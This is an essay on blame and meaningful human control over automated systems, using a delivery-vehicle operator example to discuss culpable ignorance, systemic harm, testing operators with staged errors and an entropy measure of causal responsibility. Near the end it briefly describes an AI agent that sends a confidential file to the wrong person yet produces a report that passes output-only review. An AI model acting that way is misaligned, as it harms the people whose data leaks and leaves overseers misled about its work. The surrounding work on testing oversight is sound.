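A theory that excuses people for what they never considered also seems to reward them for not thinking. The encyclopedia reports this as a common objection, and some replies to Zimmerman and Rosen lower the awareness required for blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who suspects an action might be wrong can be to blame for going ahead without being sure. William FitzPatrick argues that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from arrogance, laziness or a dismissive attitude, even if they think they are behaving well. This would cover a manager who dismisses operators' complaints about long shifts as whining. Neil Levy objects that such a manager sees no reason to listen, so it is unreasonable to expect him to. This objection seems too generous, since the complaints were evidence and the manager was able to read them.

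### Failing to meet a standard one could have met

George Sher and Randolph Clarke deny that blame requires awareness at all. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A dispute there occupies her for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Most people think she is to blame, although she meant no harm and had no reason to expect the delay.

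Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, describes a driver, Ann, who is watching the road but also thinking about a work problem she has just solved. She drives past a stop sign without seeing it and hits another car, killing a passenger. Clarke argues that Ann can be directly to blame, without any earlier fault, because she had the capacity to notice the sign and the ability to keep enough of her attention on the road. Nothing extreme interfered, such as a meteorite exploding in front of her. It was therefore reasonable to expect her to stop, and Clarke finds no excuse for her.

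Zimmerman thinks this kind of control is not enough, and that people must also be aware of what they can do. In his example, Sam walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will win a fabulous prize. He could have gone in, but his wife should not blame him for missing the prize. Clarke replies that Sam is blameless because he had no evidence of the prize. If he had read about it that morning and seen the sign in the window, his wife might have a fair complaint.

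Under Clarke's theory, the delivery operator may not be to blame, even though the wheel was on her screen and she knew what to look for. Clarke says that what others can reasonably expect of people depends on how strong their capacities are at the time, and that staying highly attentive is tiring. The operator had spent 90 minutes looking at harmless proposals, so perhaps less could reasonably be expected of her than of Ann, who was on an ordinary drive.

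Most of Clarke's excuses involve something unusual, like the meteorite, whereas monotony is a normal part of the operator's job. Even so, it is unreasonable to expect steady attention from her if hardly anyone could provide it in her place. The company could find out by showing the same image to similarly trained operators after the same 90 minutes. If nine in ten see the wheel, she probably could have seen it too, and the lapse counts against her. If only one in ten does, she would be blamed for a normal human limitation. Anthropic's paid testers did worse than one in ten late in a session, though they had less reason to care than she did.

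A high failure rate among operators does not always excuse an operator who fails. Most drivers exceed the speed limit at times, and they could easily stop. Other operators' failure to find the cyclist works as an excuse only if they were trying to find the cyclist.

Sher's theory could be harsher on the operator because it does not require her to have had control over her lapse. He asks whether she fell below a standard that applied to her, and whether the lapse came from the attitudes and habits of mind that make her the person she is. Angela Smith objects that a merely causal connection between those traits and the lapse does not justify blame, and that the lapse should reflect something about what the person values. Her objection is strong here because attention fades in almost everyone who watches a screen for long enough, so the operator's lapse reveals very little about her.

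### Blaming the operator for an earlier choice

If the operator is not to blame for failing to take the wheel, perhaps she is to blame for an earlier choice, just as people blame drunk drivers for choosing to drink. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that many apparently good examples fail because the person could not have known, when making the earlier choice, what it would lead to. He thinks philosophers can give up tracing responsibility to earlier choices, revise what they require people to know, or accept that responsibility is less common than they suppose.

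One of Vargas's examples is Jeff, a middle manager who is callous when he lays off employees. Jeff made himself callous as a teenager because it seemed to make other boys popular. At that age, he could hardly have foreseen mistreating these particular employees. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that Vargas describes the outcome too specifically. The young Jeff could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Shabo thinks this reply may work against Vargas's own examples without solving the wider problem.

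The rule about precautions helps to decide how far back to look for fault. Suppose the operator had stayed up until four the night before, knowing that tired operators miss things. She could not foresee the lorry, but she could foresee that she would be worse at spotting danger, and she knew what to do about it, so staying up was an earlier fault. Her decision two years ago to take a desk job also contributed to the accident, but nothing she could reasonably have foreseen then would have given her a reason to decline it.

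According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), Matt King argues that such cases need no tracing because recklessness or negligence fully explains them. On this view, the operator is to blame only for recklessly staying up. The remaining dispute is whether the injury makes her more blameworthy. Smith (1983) distinguishes three positions, on which culpable ignorance excuses the wrong it leads to fully, partly or not at all. If it excuses fully, an operator who stays up late and injures a cyclist is no more to blame than one who stays up late and happens to meet an empty lane.

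If the operator slept well but her attention drifted, tracing leads to whoever decided how long she would watch without a break and whoever bought a system that depends on her seeing a wheel at the edge of an image. All of these philosophers could blame a manager who knew that operators' attention would fade, knew that relying on it was wrong, and relied on it anyway. They disagree mainly about managers who never looked into the problem.

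An organisation can avoid much of this dispute by making someone responsible for investigating the risks. If a named manager accepts the task of finding out how long operators stay alert and then knowingly neglects it, that neglect meets even Zimmerman and Rosen's requirement of an earlier knowing fault. The task should be an action because, as Sher observes, people do not become aware of things at will. An instruction to "be aware of cyclists" is therefore nearly useless. It is better to have someone test the rear sensor at dusk with a fast cyclist, since they will know what to do and others can easily check whether they did it.

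### Accidents, systemic harm and accepted harm

Before blaming anyone, an organisation has to decide what kind of harm occurred. Devitt adopts the political scientist Neta Crawford's 2013 distinction between three kinds of civilian deaths in war. Some are genuine accidents. Others are systemic, meaning that an organisation's rules, procedures, training and pressures keep producing them. The third kind is foreseeable but unintended, and commanders accept these deaths to achieve a military aim when they choose weapons, tactics and rules of engagement.

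Crawford argues that systemic deaths have become a moral blind spot because militaries treat them as accidents or as a natural part of war. When an incident is too serious to explain this way, they tend to blame a few "bad apples". Devitt adds that the causes of systemic harm can be built into an AI system. For example, if engineers spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and little time teaching it to recognise hospitals, it will be worse at protecting hospitals wherever anyone uses it.

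For the delivery company, a genuine accident might happen when a hidden water main bursts and tips a vehicle onto a pedestrian. If an hourly target makes operators at every depot skim their images, the resulting injuries are systemic, even though nobody planned them. If the company has calculated that letting its vehicles use cycle lanes will cause about seven injuries a year, and allows it to speed up deliveries, the injuries are foreseeable and accepted. Responsibility gaps are plausible only for genuine accidents, because in the other two groups people had evidence of the risk or could have collected it.

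To check whether a harm is systemic, it helps to imagine a careful, well-trained replacement in the operator's chair. If the replacement would probably have approved the manoeuvre too, the harm is systemic, and dismissing the operator will not prevent the next one. Whether an injury counts as an accident can also change as evidence builds up. The company might honestly describe the first near miss in a cycle lane as an accident, but it could not honestly describe the thirtieth that way.

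Crawford wants to treat military organisations as responsible agents in their own right. Devitt accepts this as a premise but notes the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Holding only the organisation responsible also has a practical problem, because saying that the company should have known something does not give any particular person in it the duty to find out.

### Dividing the work of foresight

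The duties below follow from what each person is in a position to know. Designers know the machine but not the conditions in which it will be used. Operators know those conditions but see only a few of the machine's mistakes.

| Who | Must know | Must test | Must pass on | Must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The kinds of error the machine makes and what brings them on | The machine in bad conditions, and again after every update | Its limits, in terms a user can act on | Failed tests, and who accepted each remaining weakness |
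| Deploying organisation | The places and people involved, and the harm to expect across all its machines | Machine and operators together, under a realistic workload | Limits and accident figures to staff, and near misses to the designer | Who approved each use, and on what evidence |
| Commander or manager | Today's conditions, and how tired and busy the operators are | Whether today's plan stays within the tested limits | Changed conditions to operators, and their complaints to the organisation | Every departure from the limits, and the reason |
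| Operator | What the machine cannot detect, and how to stop it | Cameras and controls at the start of a shift | Odd behaviour, overload and fatigue | Overrides and doubtful approvals |

Designers cannot list every mistake in advance, but they can look for known kinds. Devitt mentions a model that learned to predict serious Covid from scans of patients, some of whom were lying down. These patients were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model used lying down as a sign of severe disease. Designers did not need to guess that particular error, but they do know that models pick up misleading patterns in their data, and they can test for this with patients scanned in other positions. Sebastiano Panichella, a computer scientist interviewed in the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), tests robots and drones in a similar way, by sending them through courses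 with unexpected obstacles. He aims to make them safe enough that a malfunction does not hurt anyone.

Disclosing a system's limitation transfers responsibility only if the recipient can do something about it. Sparrow is too lenient in clearing manufacturers of responsibility once they have disclosed that a weapon may attack the wrong targets. A warning deep in a manual does little for a delivery company that cannot add a sensor, and nothing for an operator who never sees the manual. A general warning that "the system may make errors" helps neither the organisation nor the operator. If the designer writes "no detection behind the vehicle", the organisation can buy a sensor or close the cycle lanes, and the approval screen can show the operator the same words.

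The commander or manager has the most to foresee on the day of use, and needs anticipatory awareness whenever nobody can intervene later. Miller lists considerations that make an autonomous weapon's unpredictability more or less acceptable, including whether it can keep learning during the mission, how much force it carries, how far it can travel and whether civilians are nearby. A depot manager can ask similar questions about vehicles, such as whether their software changed overnight, how long they will drive without a connection and whether a school has let its pupils out early.

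The operator has few duties because she has the least time and sees the least of the operation. She should report fatigue if she notices it, and she must be able to do so without losing pay. But people whose attention has drifted may not notice, so the manager has to schedule breaks without waiting for her to ask. She cannot be negligent for failing to consider the fleet's injury rate if nobody told her what it was.

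Each risk on the list needs one named person who decides whether to accept it, even if several people supply the evidence. Otherwise the designer and the company will each assume that the other tested the vehicles in cycle lanes. The named person also has to reopen the decision when something changes. If a vehicle injures someone in a way nobody had reason to expect, the company may owe compensation even though nobody is to blame. The company then has to decide whether to send out the other 199 vehicles the next morning, and whoever decides can no longer say that another such injury would be unforeseeable.

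## Testing whether operators are in control

Suppose the delivery company has fitted rear cameras and given each operator fewer vehicles. Before it lets the fleet back into cycle lanes, it needs to know whether its operators can now stop a dangerous manoeuvre. It can't tell from the evidence it already has, which is that an operator sits at the desk on every shift, the log contains thousands of her approvals, and she tells her manager that she feels in control.

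An operator's presence is the weakest evidence that she is in control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that having people in oversight roles does not guarantee lower risk and may create an illusion of control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

An approval log is weak evidence that an operator is in control. One operator might study every image while another clicks "approve" without looking. If all sixty proposals in a shift are safe, both logs will show sixty approvals and no accidents. The logs can differ only when a proposal ought to be rejected, which may not happen for months. An operator's feeling of control is also weak evidence, because an operator who never notices a cyclist in danger has no reason to feel that she has lost control.

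### What a test has to show

The tracking condition applies to a machine and its operator together, so testers have to change something that matters and see whether the outcome changes. They could ask an operator to approve or reject a manoeuvre on the same street twice, once with a cyclist approaching and once without. If she gives the same answer both times, she is not responding to the cyclist.

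Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices that the machine is making an error and decides whether to override it. Synergy means that person and machine do better together than either does alone. To show synergy, testers have to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The company should include the test of the machine alone because an operator can make things worse, for example by ordering a vehicle to move when it has rightly stopped.

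If the operator fails, the company needs to know why. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for monitoring and intervening, and the company could use a different check for each.

| What may be missing | How to check | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See whether the cyclist appears on the screen in time | Cameras and alerts |
| Detection | Ask the operator where the cyclist was | Display, workload and breaks |
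| Interpretation | Ask her what was about to happen | Training |
| Ability to act | See whether she rejects the manoeuvre after noticing the danger | Authority and targets |
| A workable intervention | See whether the vehicle stops in time | Controls and brakes |

### A triage experiment with three team designs

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tried to measure control in an experiment. They ran it in the Netherlands in February 2021, when many people feared that Covid would leave hospitals unable to treat every patient. Twenty-one volunteers, none with a medical background, played a physician in a computer simulation.

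In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant sent each one to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. A card showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants also had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines, which were meant to benefit as many people as possible. Patients could get worse or die while they waited.

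Everyone did the first round alone. They then did three rounds with a software agent, in random order:

- In the advice design, the agent offered statistics and a recommendation, and the participant decided.
- In the divided design, the participant and the agent shared out the patients, and each decided on their own share.
- In the autonomous design, the agent decided on every patient, following instructions it had received beforehand.

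The instructions came from a questionnaire that participants completed after the solo round. It asked whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. The researchers built each participant's answers into a personal agent for the divided and autonomous designs. This agent calculated

triage score = severity of symptoms (1 to 3) + priority (−1 to 1),

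where priority combined fitness with the four social factors. A patient with a score of 3 or more went to intensive care, and one with a score from 2 up to 3 went to the ward. The rest went home. If no suitable bed was free, the patient received the next level of care down.

Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A 62-year-old married nurse and a 28-year-old single male librarian both have moderate symptoms and low fitness. The nurse scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed, while the librarian scores 1.2 and goes home. In the divided design, the agent handed the participant the patients whose scores were similar. It also alerted the participant when a bed shortage forced it to give a patient less care, so that the participant could take over.

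The researchers measured three components of control. Subjective control is how much people feel in control, normative control is their ability to keep the team within an outside authority's guidelines, and moral control is their ability to make the team act on their own moral values.

| Component | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions, plus contentment with four randomly chosen decisions | No significant difference between designs |
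| Normative control | Share of decisions that a medical expert had judged to follow the guidelines | 54% overall, and highest in the divided design |
| Moral control | Match between decisions and the participant's stated preferences | Close to zero in every design |

Compliance with the guidelines was second highest in the advice design. The autonomous agent did not do significantly better than participants working alone. Simulated patient survival was highest in the advice and divided designs. Participants liked the autonomous design least and found it least believable, but it burdened them least with moral choices.

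### Did participants really have more control?

The experiment happens to include all the comparisons needed to test for synergy. The divided team complied better than either the person or the agent alone, which looks like synergy, though other explanations are possible.

Practice could explain some of the improvement over the solo round, since everyone did that round first. It cannot explain why the divided design did better than the autonomous one, because participants did those rounds in random order. However, each design had its own set of 16 patients. The researchers tried to make the sets similar, but if the divided round happened to contain clearer cases, compliance would have been higher regardless of who made the decisions. Rotating the sets between designs would have ruled this out.

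Team compliance also depends on the agent's scoring rule. Participants made no triage decisions in the autonomous round, so their scores measure how well the rule, adjusted by a few questionnaire answers, matched the expert's opinion. In the divided round, the score combines the agent's decisions with the participant's, so a participant who decided badly could still score well if the agent handled enough of the patients. Scoring the agent's and the participant's decisions separately would have revealed this.

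An agent could lower the compliance score by doing what its user wanted. The guidelines favoured younger patients, but the agent favoured older ones if the participant did. Her values then shaped the agent's behaviour as intended, but the lower score could count as evidence against her having normative control.

The 54% figure does not mean that participants got almost half of their decisions wrong, because the expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience, judged the patients one at a time without knowing how many beds were free. If a patient needed intensive care and all three beds were full, the participant might have had no option that complied with the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues think many participants also broke the guidelines for one patient to save a bed for a sicker one, but they concede that their design cannot show whether this happened.

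According to the paper's abstract, participants in the advice and divided designs "were able to exercise more control". This claim rests on compliance with the guidelines, since neither ratings of control nor contentment with decisions differed significantly. The paper also concludes that its subjective measures were sensitive enough to distinguish the designs, but the ratings that differed were of moral burden, enjoyment and believability, not control. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference in control ratings does not show that the designs felt equally controllable.

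The measure of moral control gave the wrong result for the autonomous design. The agent applied each participant's stated preferences, so the score should have been positive, but it averaged −0.14. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to the questionnaire, which asked about values in the abstract and probably did not make people think hard. The scoring may also be at fault, because it partly reflects the shortage of beds. A patient from a favoured group scored 1 if sent to intensive care, 0 if sent to the ward and −1 if sent home. If all 16 patients belonged to favoured groups and each bed was used once, three would go to intensive care and seven would go home, so the average would be (3 − 7)/16 = −0.25, however faithfully the agent followed its instructions.

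The experiment is modest evidence that sharing patients between a person and an agent can work better than leaving them all to the agent. It is much weaker evidence of who was in control. The researchers call compliance with the guidelines a weak measure of control, because a team can comply by coincidence. A better test would be to change the guidelines between rounds, for example by giving pregnant patients priority, and check whether the team's decisions changed to match.

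### Triage with health professionals

The same research group had already tested an earlier version of the simulation with seven health professionals in November 2020 (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*). Three worked in hospitals and four had done triage as volunteers. Each spent about two hours with an interviewer and thought aloud while working. They rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100. They all worked alone first, then with the advice design, the divided design and finally the autonomous design.

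With the advice design, the professionals felt responsible for the patients and adequately in control. With the divided design, they valued being able to overrule the agent's choice of who took which patient, but most struggled to keep an overview because each bed the agent filled was no longer available to them.

In the autonomous design, participants felt neither in control of the agent's decisions nor responsible for them. They had given the agent its values beforehand, but none experienced this as control. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and responsibility when the consequences of their choices appear only later.

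Delay is a plausible cause, but the autonomous design also differed in other ways. The professionals could not overrule the agent, it worked too fast for them to follow, and this round always came last. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers could let people set the agent's values beforehand and still overrule it during the task. The effect of delay matters for prior control because the person at the delivery company who marks emergency stopping places may have considerable control over what happens months later but feel almost none.

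The agents could explain how confident they were, which facts about a patient mattered most, and why they had chosen one kind of care over another. The professionals seldom used these explanations under time pressure. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Yet afterwards they all called the explanations useful. A company that only asks its operators for their opinions could therefore pay for explanations they seldom read. It should also record how often operators open an explanation and whether they then change their decision.

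The advice design illustrates why felt control is not enough, because the professionals felt in control while being mistaken about whose judgement they were following. They assumed that the advice represented the judgement of doctors in general, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the researchers had based it on the choices of ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds. When the advice differed from their own opinion, many of the professionals took this as a sign to change their decision. The study did not measure whether these changes made their decisions worse.

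Most of the professionals preferred the advice design, mainly because they felt in complete control of the decisions, whereas the lay participants complied best in the divided design. The two groups worked with different agents, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a company choosing the design that feels most controllable may not get the best performance.

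### Staging machine errors

The delivery company can do better by testing its own operators at a copy of their desk, connected to street recordings instead of moving vehicles. They work a normal shift with the usual number of alerts, and a few of the proposals are dangerous. The company tells them that this will happen but not when.

Engineers, operators and cyclists choose the errors together. In one recording, a cyclist approaches from behind. In another, a dirty lens hides half the lane, but the software labels the lane "clear". In a third, the proposal would leave the vehicle on a tram track. Each dangerous scene has a safe counterpart that is otherwise as similar as possible, so the testers can see whether the danger itself changes the operator's decision.

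In a test, operators should keep all their usual options, including leaving the vehicle where it is while they look at another camera. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises most earlier experiments for using short interactions and sacrifice dilemmas with only two choices, although people facing real moral problems can often find an option in between.

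The test also has to last long enough to show what happens to an operator who has seen nothing wrong for an hour and a half, so some of the staged errors should come late in the shift. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes a task in which a person has 20 minutes to check the work of an automated exam marker, which is too short to show this.

Testers should count detections and corrections separately. Suppose an operator is asked to approve 40 dangerous manoeuvres over several shifts. She notices the danger in 36, tries to prevent the manoeuvre in 34, and succeeds in 30. Her detection rate is 90% and her correction rate is 75%. In two cases she saw the danger but approved the manoeuvre anyway, perhaps because of an hourly target, and in four she acted too late. More training in spotting hazards such as cyclists would not help in these six cases, because she had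 already noticed the danger.

The count must include safe proposals too, since an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for signs of a problem among ordinary events. A standard measure of how well someone tells the two apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of dangerous proposals she rejects and F is the share of safe ones she rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. An operator who rejects 90% of dangerous proposals and 50% of safe ones has a d′ of 1.28. Another who rejects 80% of dangerous proposals and 5% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.49.

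The operator with the higher d′ is much better at telling danger from safety, but she lets through twice as many dangerous manoeuvres as her colleague. If a needless rejection only delays a parcel, the company should ask her to be more cautious. The colleague is already cautious but needs a better view of the street or more practice, because the colleague's needless rejections will lengthen the queue and leave less time for each alert.

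If two operators share a desk, the company should test them as a pair, because each may do well alone but rely on the other when they work together. In a worked example about hiring, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse because the organisation had formally named two overseers.

### Response times and situation awareness

An operator's average response time can be misleading. Suppose a cyclist will reach the vehicle in four seconds, and the operator stops the vehicle after three seconds in nine trials and after nine seconds in the tenth. Her average is 3.6 seconds, which is under the limit, but in the tenth trial the vehicle would have hit the cyclist. Trials in which she never responds have no response time, so the average leaves out the worst cases. The company should report the share of trials in which the vehicle stopped in time. It should start timing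 when the danger becomes visible and include the connection delay and braking time.

An operator may also stop a vehicle for the wrong reason. If she rejects the cycle lane because she believes it is closed for roadworks, the cyclist is safe only by luck. Questions that probe her situation awareness can reveal this. Devitt uses three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the situation, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. At the delivery desk, the matching questions might be "Is anyone behind the vehicle?", "Does the vehicle have room to pull out?" and "Where will the cyclist be in four seconds?"

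Devitt mentions three established ways to measure situation awareness. In SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), testers freeze the simulation at unannounced moments, hide the displays and ask the operator questions. This shows what she knows, but it interrupts her work, and repeated questions about cyclists may teach her to look for them. In SPAM (the Situation Present Assessment Method), she answers while she works and can still see the displays. Testers record the speed and accuracy of her answers, but the questions add to her workload. In SART (the Situation Awareness Rating Technique), she rates her own awareness, usually afterwards. SART is easy to use but has the same problem as feelings of control, since people cannot easily rate their awareness of something they missed.

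The company could use SAGAT in a few separate sessions so that the interruptions do not distort its detection rates. The questions should also test what operators understand about the machine. Devitt, drawing on the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, says that people working with AI need to be prepared for its perceptual limits, hidden biases and brittleness in new situations. An operator who can describe the street perfectly but wrongly believes that the vehicle checks behind itself does not understand the situation well enough.

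### Devitt's questions about decision responsibility

Staged errors show what an operator did but often not why. Devitt suggests adding questions to the critical decision method, an established interview technique for studying how people make decisions at work. The questions come under three headings:

- Decision responsibility: when did the operator feel responsible, when did she not, and how did she work out which person or system was responsible?
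- Agency and autonomy: when did she feel free to apply her own considerations, and when exactly did that stop?
- Capability: when did she feel that she had the skills, knowledge and abilities to decide, and when did she not?

Under each heading, the interviewer also asks what in the situation affected the feeling. The answers can show which part of the process the company needs to change. For example, an operator watching a recording of her own test might say that she saw the cyclist's wheel but no longer felt free to reject the manoeuvre once three alerts were waiting, because her manager had spoken to her about the hourly target. With only a detection test, the company might have blamed her eyesight. The company can check her account by suspending the target and staging similar errors. If she then rejects the faulty manoeuvres, the target was probably part of the problem.

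A recording is better than a questionnaire completed afterwards. Van den Bosch and colleagues came to doubt their rating scales, which asked people to remember how a decision had felt. They suggest reconstructing the situation, having the person make the decision again, and then holding an open interview guided by questions.

Even in a good interview, operators may not know why they acted or may give the answer that protects their job, so someone other than their manager should conduct it. Devitt suspects that operators feel less responsible when they defer to automation and more responsible when they distrust it, but calls for more research. Studies outside triage have begun to examine this. How responsible operators feel is also different from how much they contributed, which researchers can estimate from the data with a measure based on entropy.

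### How many staged errors are enough?

Suppose an operator catches all 30 staged errors. Her true miss rate could still be about 10%. If she misses each error independently with probability p, her chance of catching all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An operator with a miss rate of p = 0.10 would still get a perfect score on n = 30 tests about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Testers usually rule out only the miss rates that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

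| Staged errors, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often danger arises. Suppose the software proposes entering a cycle lane 1,000 times a day, and one in 1,000 of these proposals is dangerous. If operators miss 9.5% of the dangerous ones, they approve about 35 a year. If they miss 1%, they approve fewer than four. Operators who catch all 30 errors in a test could therefore still approve a dangerous proposal every ten or eleven days.

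Waiting for real errors would take too long and put cyclists at risk. An operator who handles 40 of these proposals a shift for 220 shifts a year would receive about nine dangerous ones a year, so she would need more than three years to receive 30.

Staging more errors speeds up the test but makes it less realistic. If one proposal in ten is dangerous, operators will watch much more carefully than they do when it is one in 1,000, and their scores will be too high. At one staged error a shift, a single operator would need well over a year to face 299, but twenty operators could together face that many in 15 shifts. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts spread the errors even further, so that each tester saw only one dangerous command. This kept the danger rare and gave a good estimate for the group, but very little information about any one tester.

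A group average can hide an operator who misses many errors. If 19 of the 20 operators never miss an error and the other misses half, the group's miss rate is 2.5%, but a cyclist near a vehicle that operator supervises faces a much higher risk than the average reflects. The company could use the pooled test to decide whether the desk is safe in general, and give extra trials to anyone who misses more than one error.

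Requiring a perfect score is also a poor rule, because an operator with a true miss rate of 0.2% would miss at least once in 299 trials about 45% of the time. To allow one miss and still show that the rate is below 1%, the company needs about 470 trials. If it cannot run that many, it does not know whether its operators are good enough to be the main protection against a fatal collision, and it should rely on a sensor that stops the vehicle automatically. The company can test the sensor thousands of times, and boredom will not affect the sensor's performance.

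### Setting a pass mark and testing again

Many organisations would prefer to test operator control with a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine one based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor would confirm that the operator had been told about automation bias and trained in the system's limits, and that the system had a stop button. This is quick, but a company could pass even if its operators missed most of the system's dangerous proposals.

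Langer and colleagues consider empirical tests more informative but note that they require people who can design and interpret them, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that small businesses may be unable to afford them. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. The possible harm would be a better guide to when a test is necessary. A checklist may be enough for an operator who approves changes to delivery times, but one who approves entries into cycle lanes needs to be tested with staged errors even if the checklist is fully met.

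Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards. The company should therefore set its pass mark before the test. It might require operators to prevent at least 95% of the staged dangerous manoeuvres, and keep the vehicles out of cycle lanes if the operators fall short. Whoever sets that figure is making a moral decision about how much risk cyclists should bear, and should sign the decision.

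There is no generally accepted test of operator control. A symposium of NATO STO, the alliance's Science and Technology Organization, called for robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* reports a NATO research group's view that such control is part of a complex system of people and technology, not a simple attribute. A pass at the delivery desk therefore applies only to the combination of operators, software, displays, workload and rules that was tested. If the company adds four vehicles to each desk, the old result no longer shows that its operators are in control. Repeating the full test after every software update would be impractical, but the company could run a short set of staged errors after small changes and the full test after large ones.

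Software agents are harder to test than delivery vehicles because they can do so many things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures beforehand, and that checking only its finished work does not reliably catch its mistakes. An agent might write an excellent report after sending a confidential file to the wrong person, and a reviewer who reads only the report would approve it. The paper concludes that people must supervise agents as they work.

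The same argument limits how far anyone can rely on that supervision. If testers cannot list all of an agent's possible failures, they cannot stage them all, so they cannot know whether a supervisor would catch the ones they left out. Real-time supervision may still help, but it does not make up for giving an agent untested permissions. An organisation should restrict an agent to actions that the organisation can undo or whose failures it has staged, and extend the agent's permissions as the tests improve.

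Testing should continue after release for vehicles too. The staged alerts that operators practise on during real shifts can also serve as a test, as long as they don't delay any real alert. The delivery company should also turn each near miss into a new recording for the test desk, starting with the cyclist and the parked lorry.

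## Calculating the operator's share in outcomes

Tests with staged errors measure how often the delivery company's operators stop a dangerous manoeuvre, but not how much the operators shape what the vehicles do on an ordinary day. If the vehicles would have done nearly the same with nobody at the desk, the operator has very little influence over them, even if a contract makes her "responsible for the safe operation" of eight vehicles.

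*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines the operator's share as the fraction of the variation in outcomes, from 0 to 1, that remains unpredictable to someone who knows everything on the machine's side. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility and do not offer it as a measure of blame.

### Entropy and conditional entropy

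The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and an event with a probability of one in four carries two. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Let X be the operator's choice to stop a vehicle or let it go. If she stops half of the vehicles, the entropy H(X) is 1 bit, and an observer can predict her choices no better than by tossing a coin. If she stops one vehicle in a hundred, H(X) is only 0.08 bits, because "go" is nearly always the right guess.

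Now let the observer see Y, the machine's recommendation. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her choice that remains on average. To calculate it, one takes the entropy of her choices separately for each recommendation and then averages the results, giving more weight to the recommendation the machine makes more often. The operator's share is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The operator's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines what she does, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation does not help the observer predict what she does at all.

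In the general formula, Y covers everything the machine senses, infers and selects, and the system's final action replaces X. The shorter version is enough when the machine only makes recommendations and the operator makes the final decision.

### An example with 1,000 alerts

Suppose the delivery company's new software adds a recommendation to every alert, either to stop and wait or to go ahead. The operator decides. After 1,000 alerts, the log contains these totals:

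| | Operator stops | Operator goes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends stopping | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Machine recommends going | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

1. Without the recommendation, an observer knows only that she stops 30.5% of the time. The uncertainty is H(X) = −0.305 log₂ 0.305 − 0.695 log₂ 0.695 = 0.5225 + 0.3648 = 0.8873 bits.
2. When the machine recommends stopping, she stops 90% of the time (270 of 300). The uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.1368 + 0.3322 = 0.4690 bits.
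3. When the machine recommends going, she stops 5% of the time (35 of 700). The uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.2161 + 0.0703 = 0.2864 bits.
4. The machine recommends stopping in 30% of alerts and going in 70%, so H(X|Y) = 0.3 × 0.4690 + 0.7 × 0.2864 = 0.3412 bits.
5. Her share is 0.3412 / 0.8873 = 0.38.

She departed from the recommendation in only 65 of 1,000 alerts, or 6.5%. Her share of 0.38 is much larger because it is based on uncertainty, and even a 5% chance of a stop leaves more than a quarter of the uncertainty of a coin toss. The share therefore does not mean that she decided 38% of the cases.

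The share also depends on measuring uncertainty in bits. An observer who always guesses "go" is wrong in 305 alerts, and one who guesses that the operator will follow the recommendation is wrong in 65. A share based on wrong guesses would be 65/305, or 0.21. Neither this figure nor the one based on bits is more correct, so the measure is more useful for comparing operators or designs than for deciding how much of an outcome to attribute to someone.

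### Results for an automated weapon

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that finds objects, classifies each one as a target or not, and leaves an operator to decide whether to attack. They had no data from a real weapon, so they calculated how an ideal operator would behave under these assumptions:

- The operator and the machine each observe a different property of the object, such as how it looks and what signals it emits, and their errors are uncorrelated.
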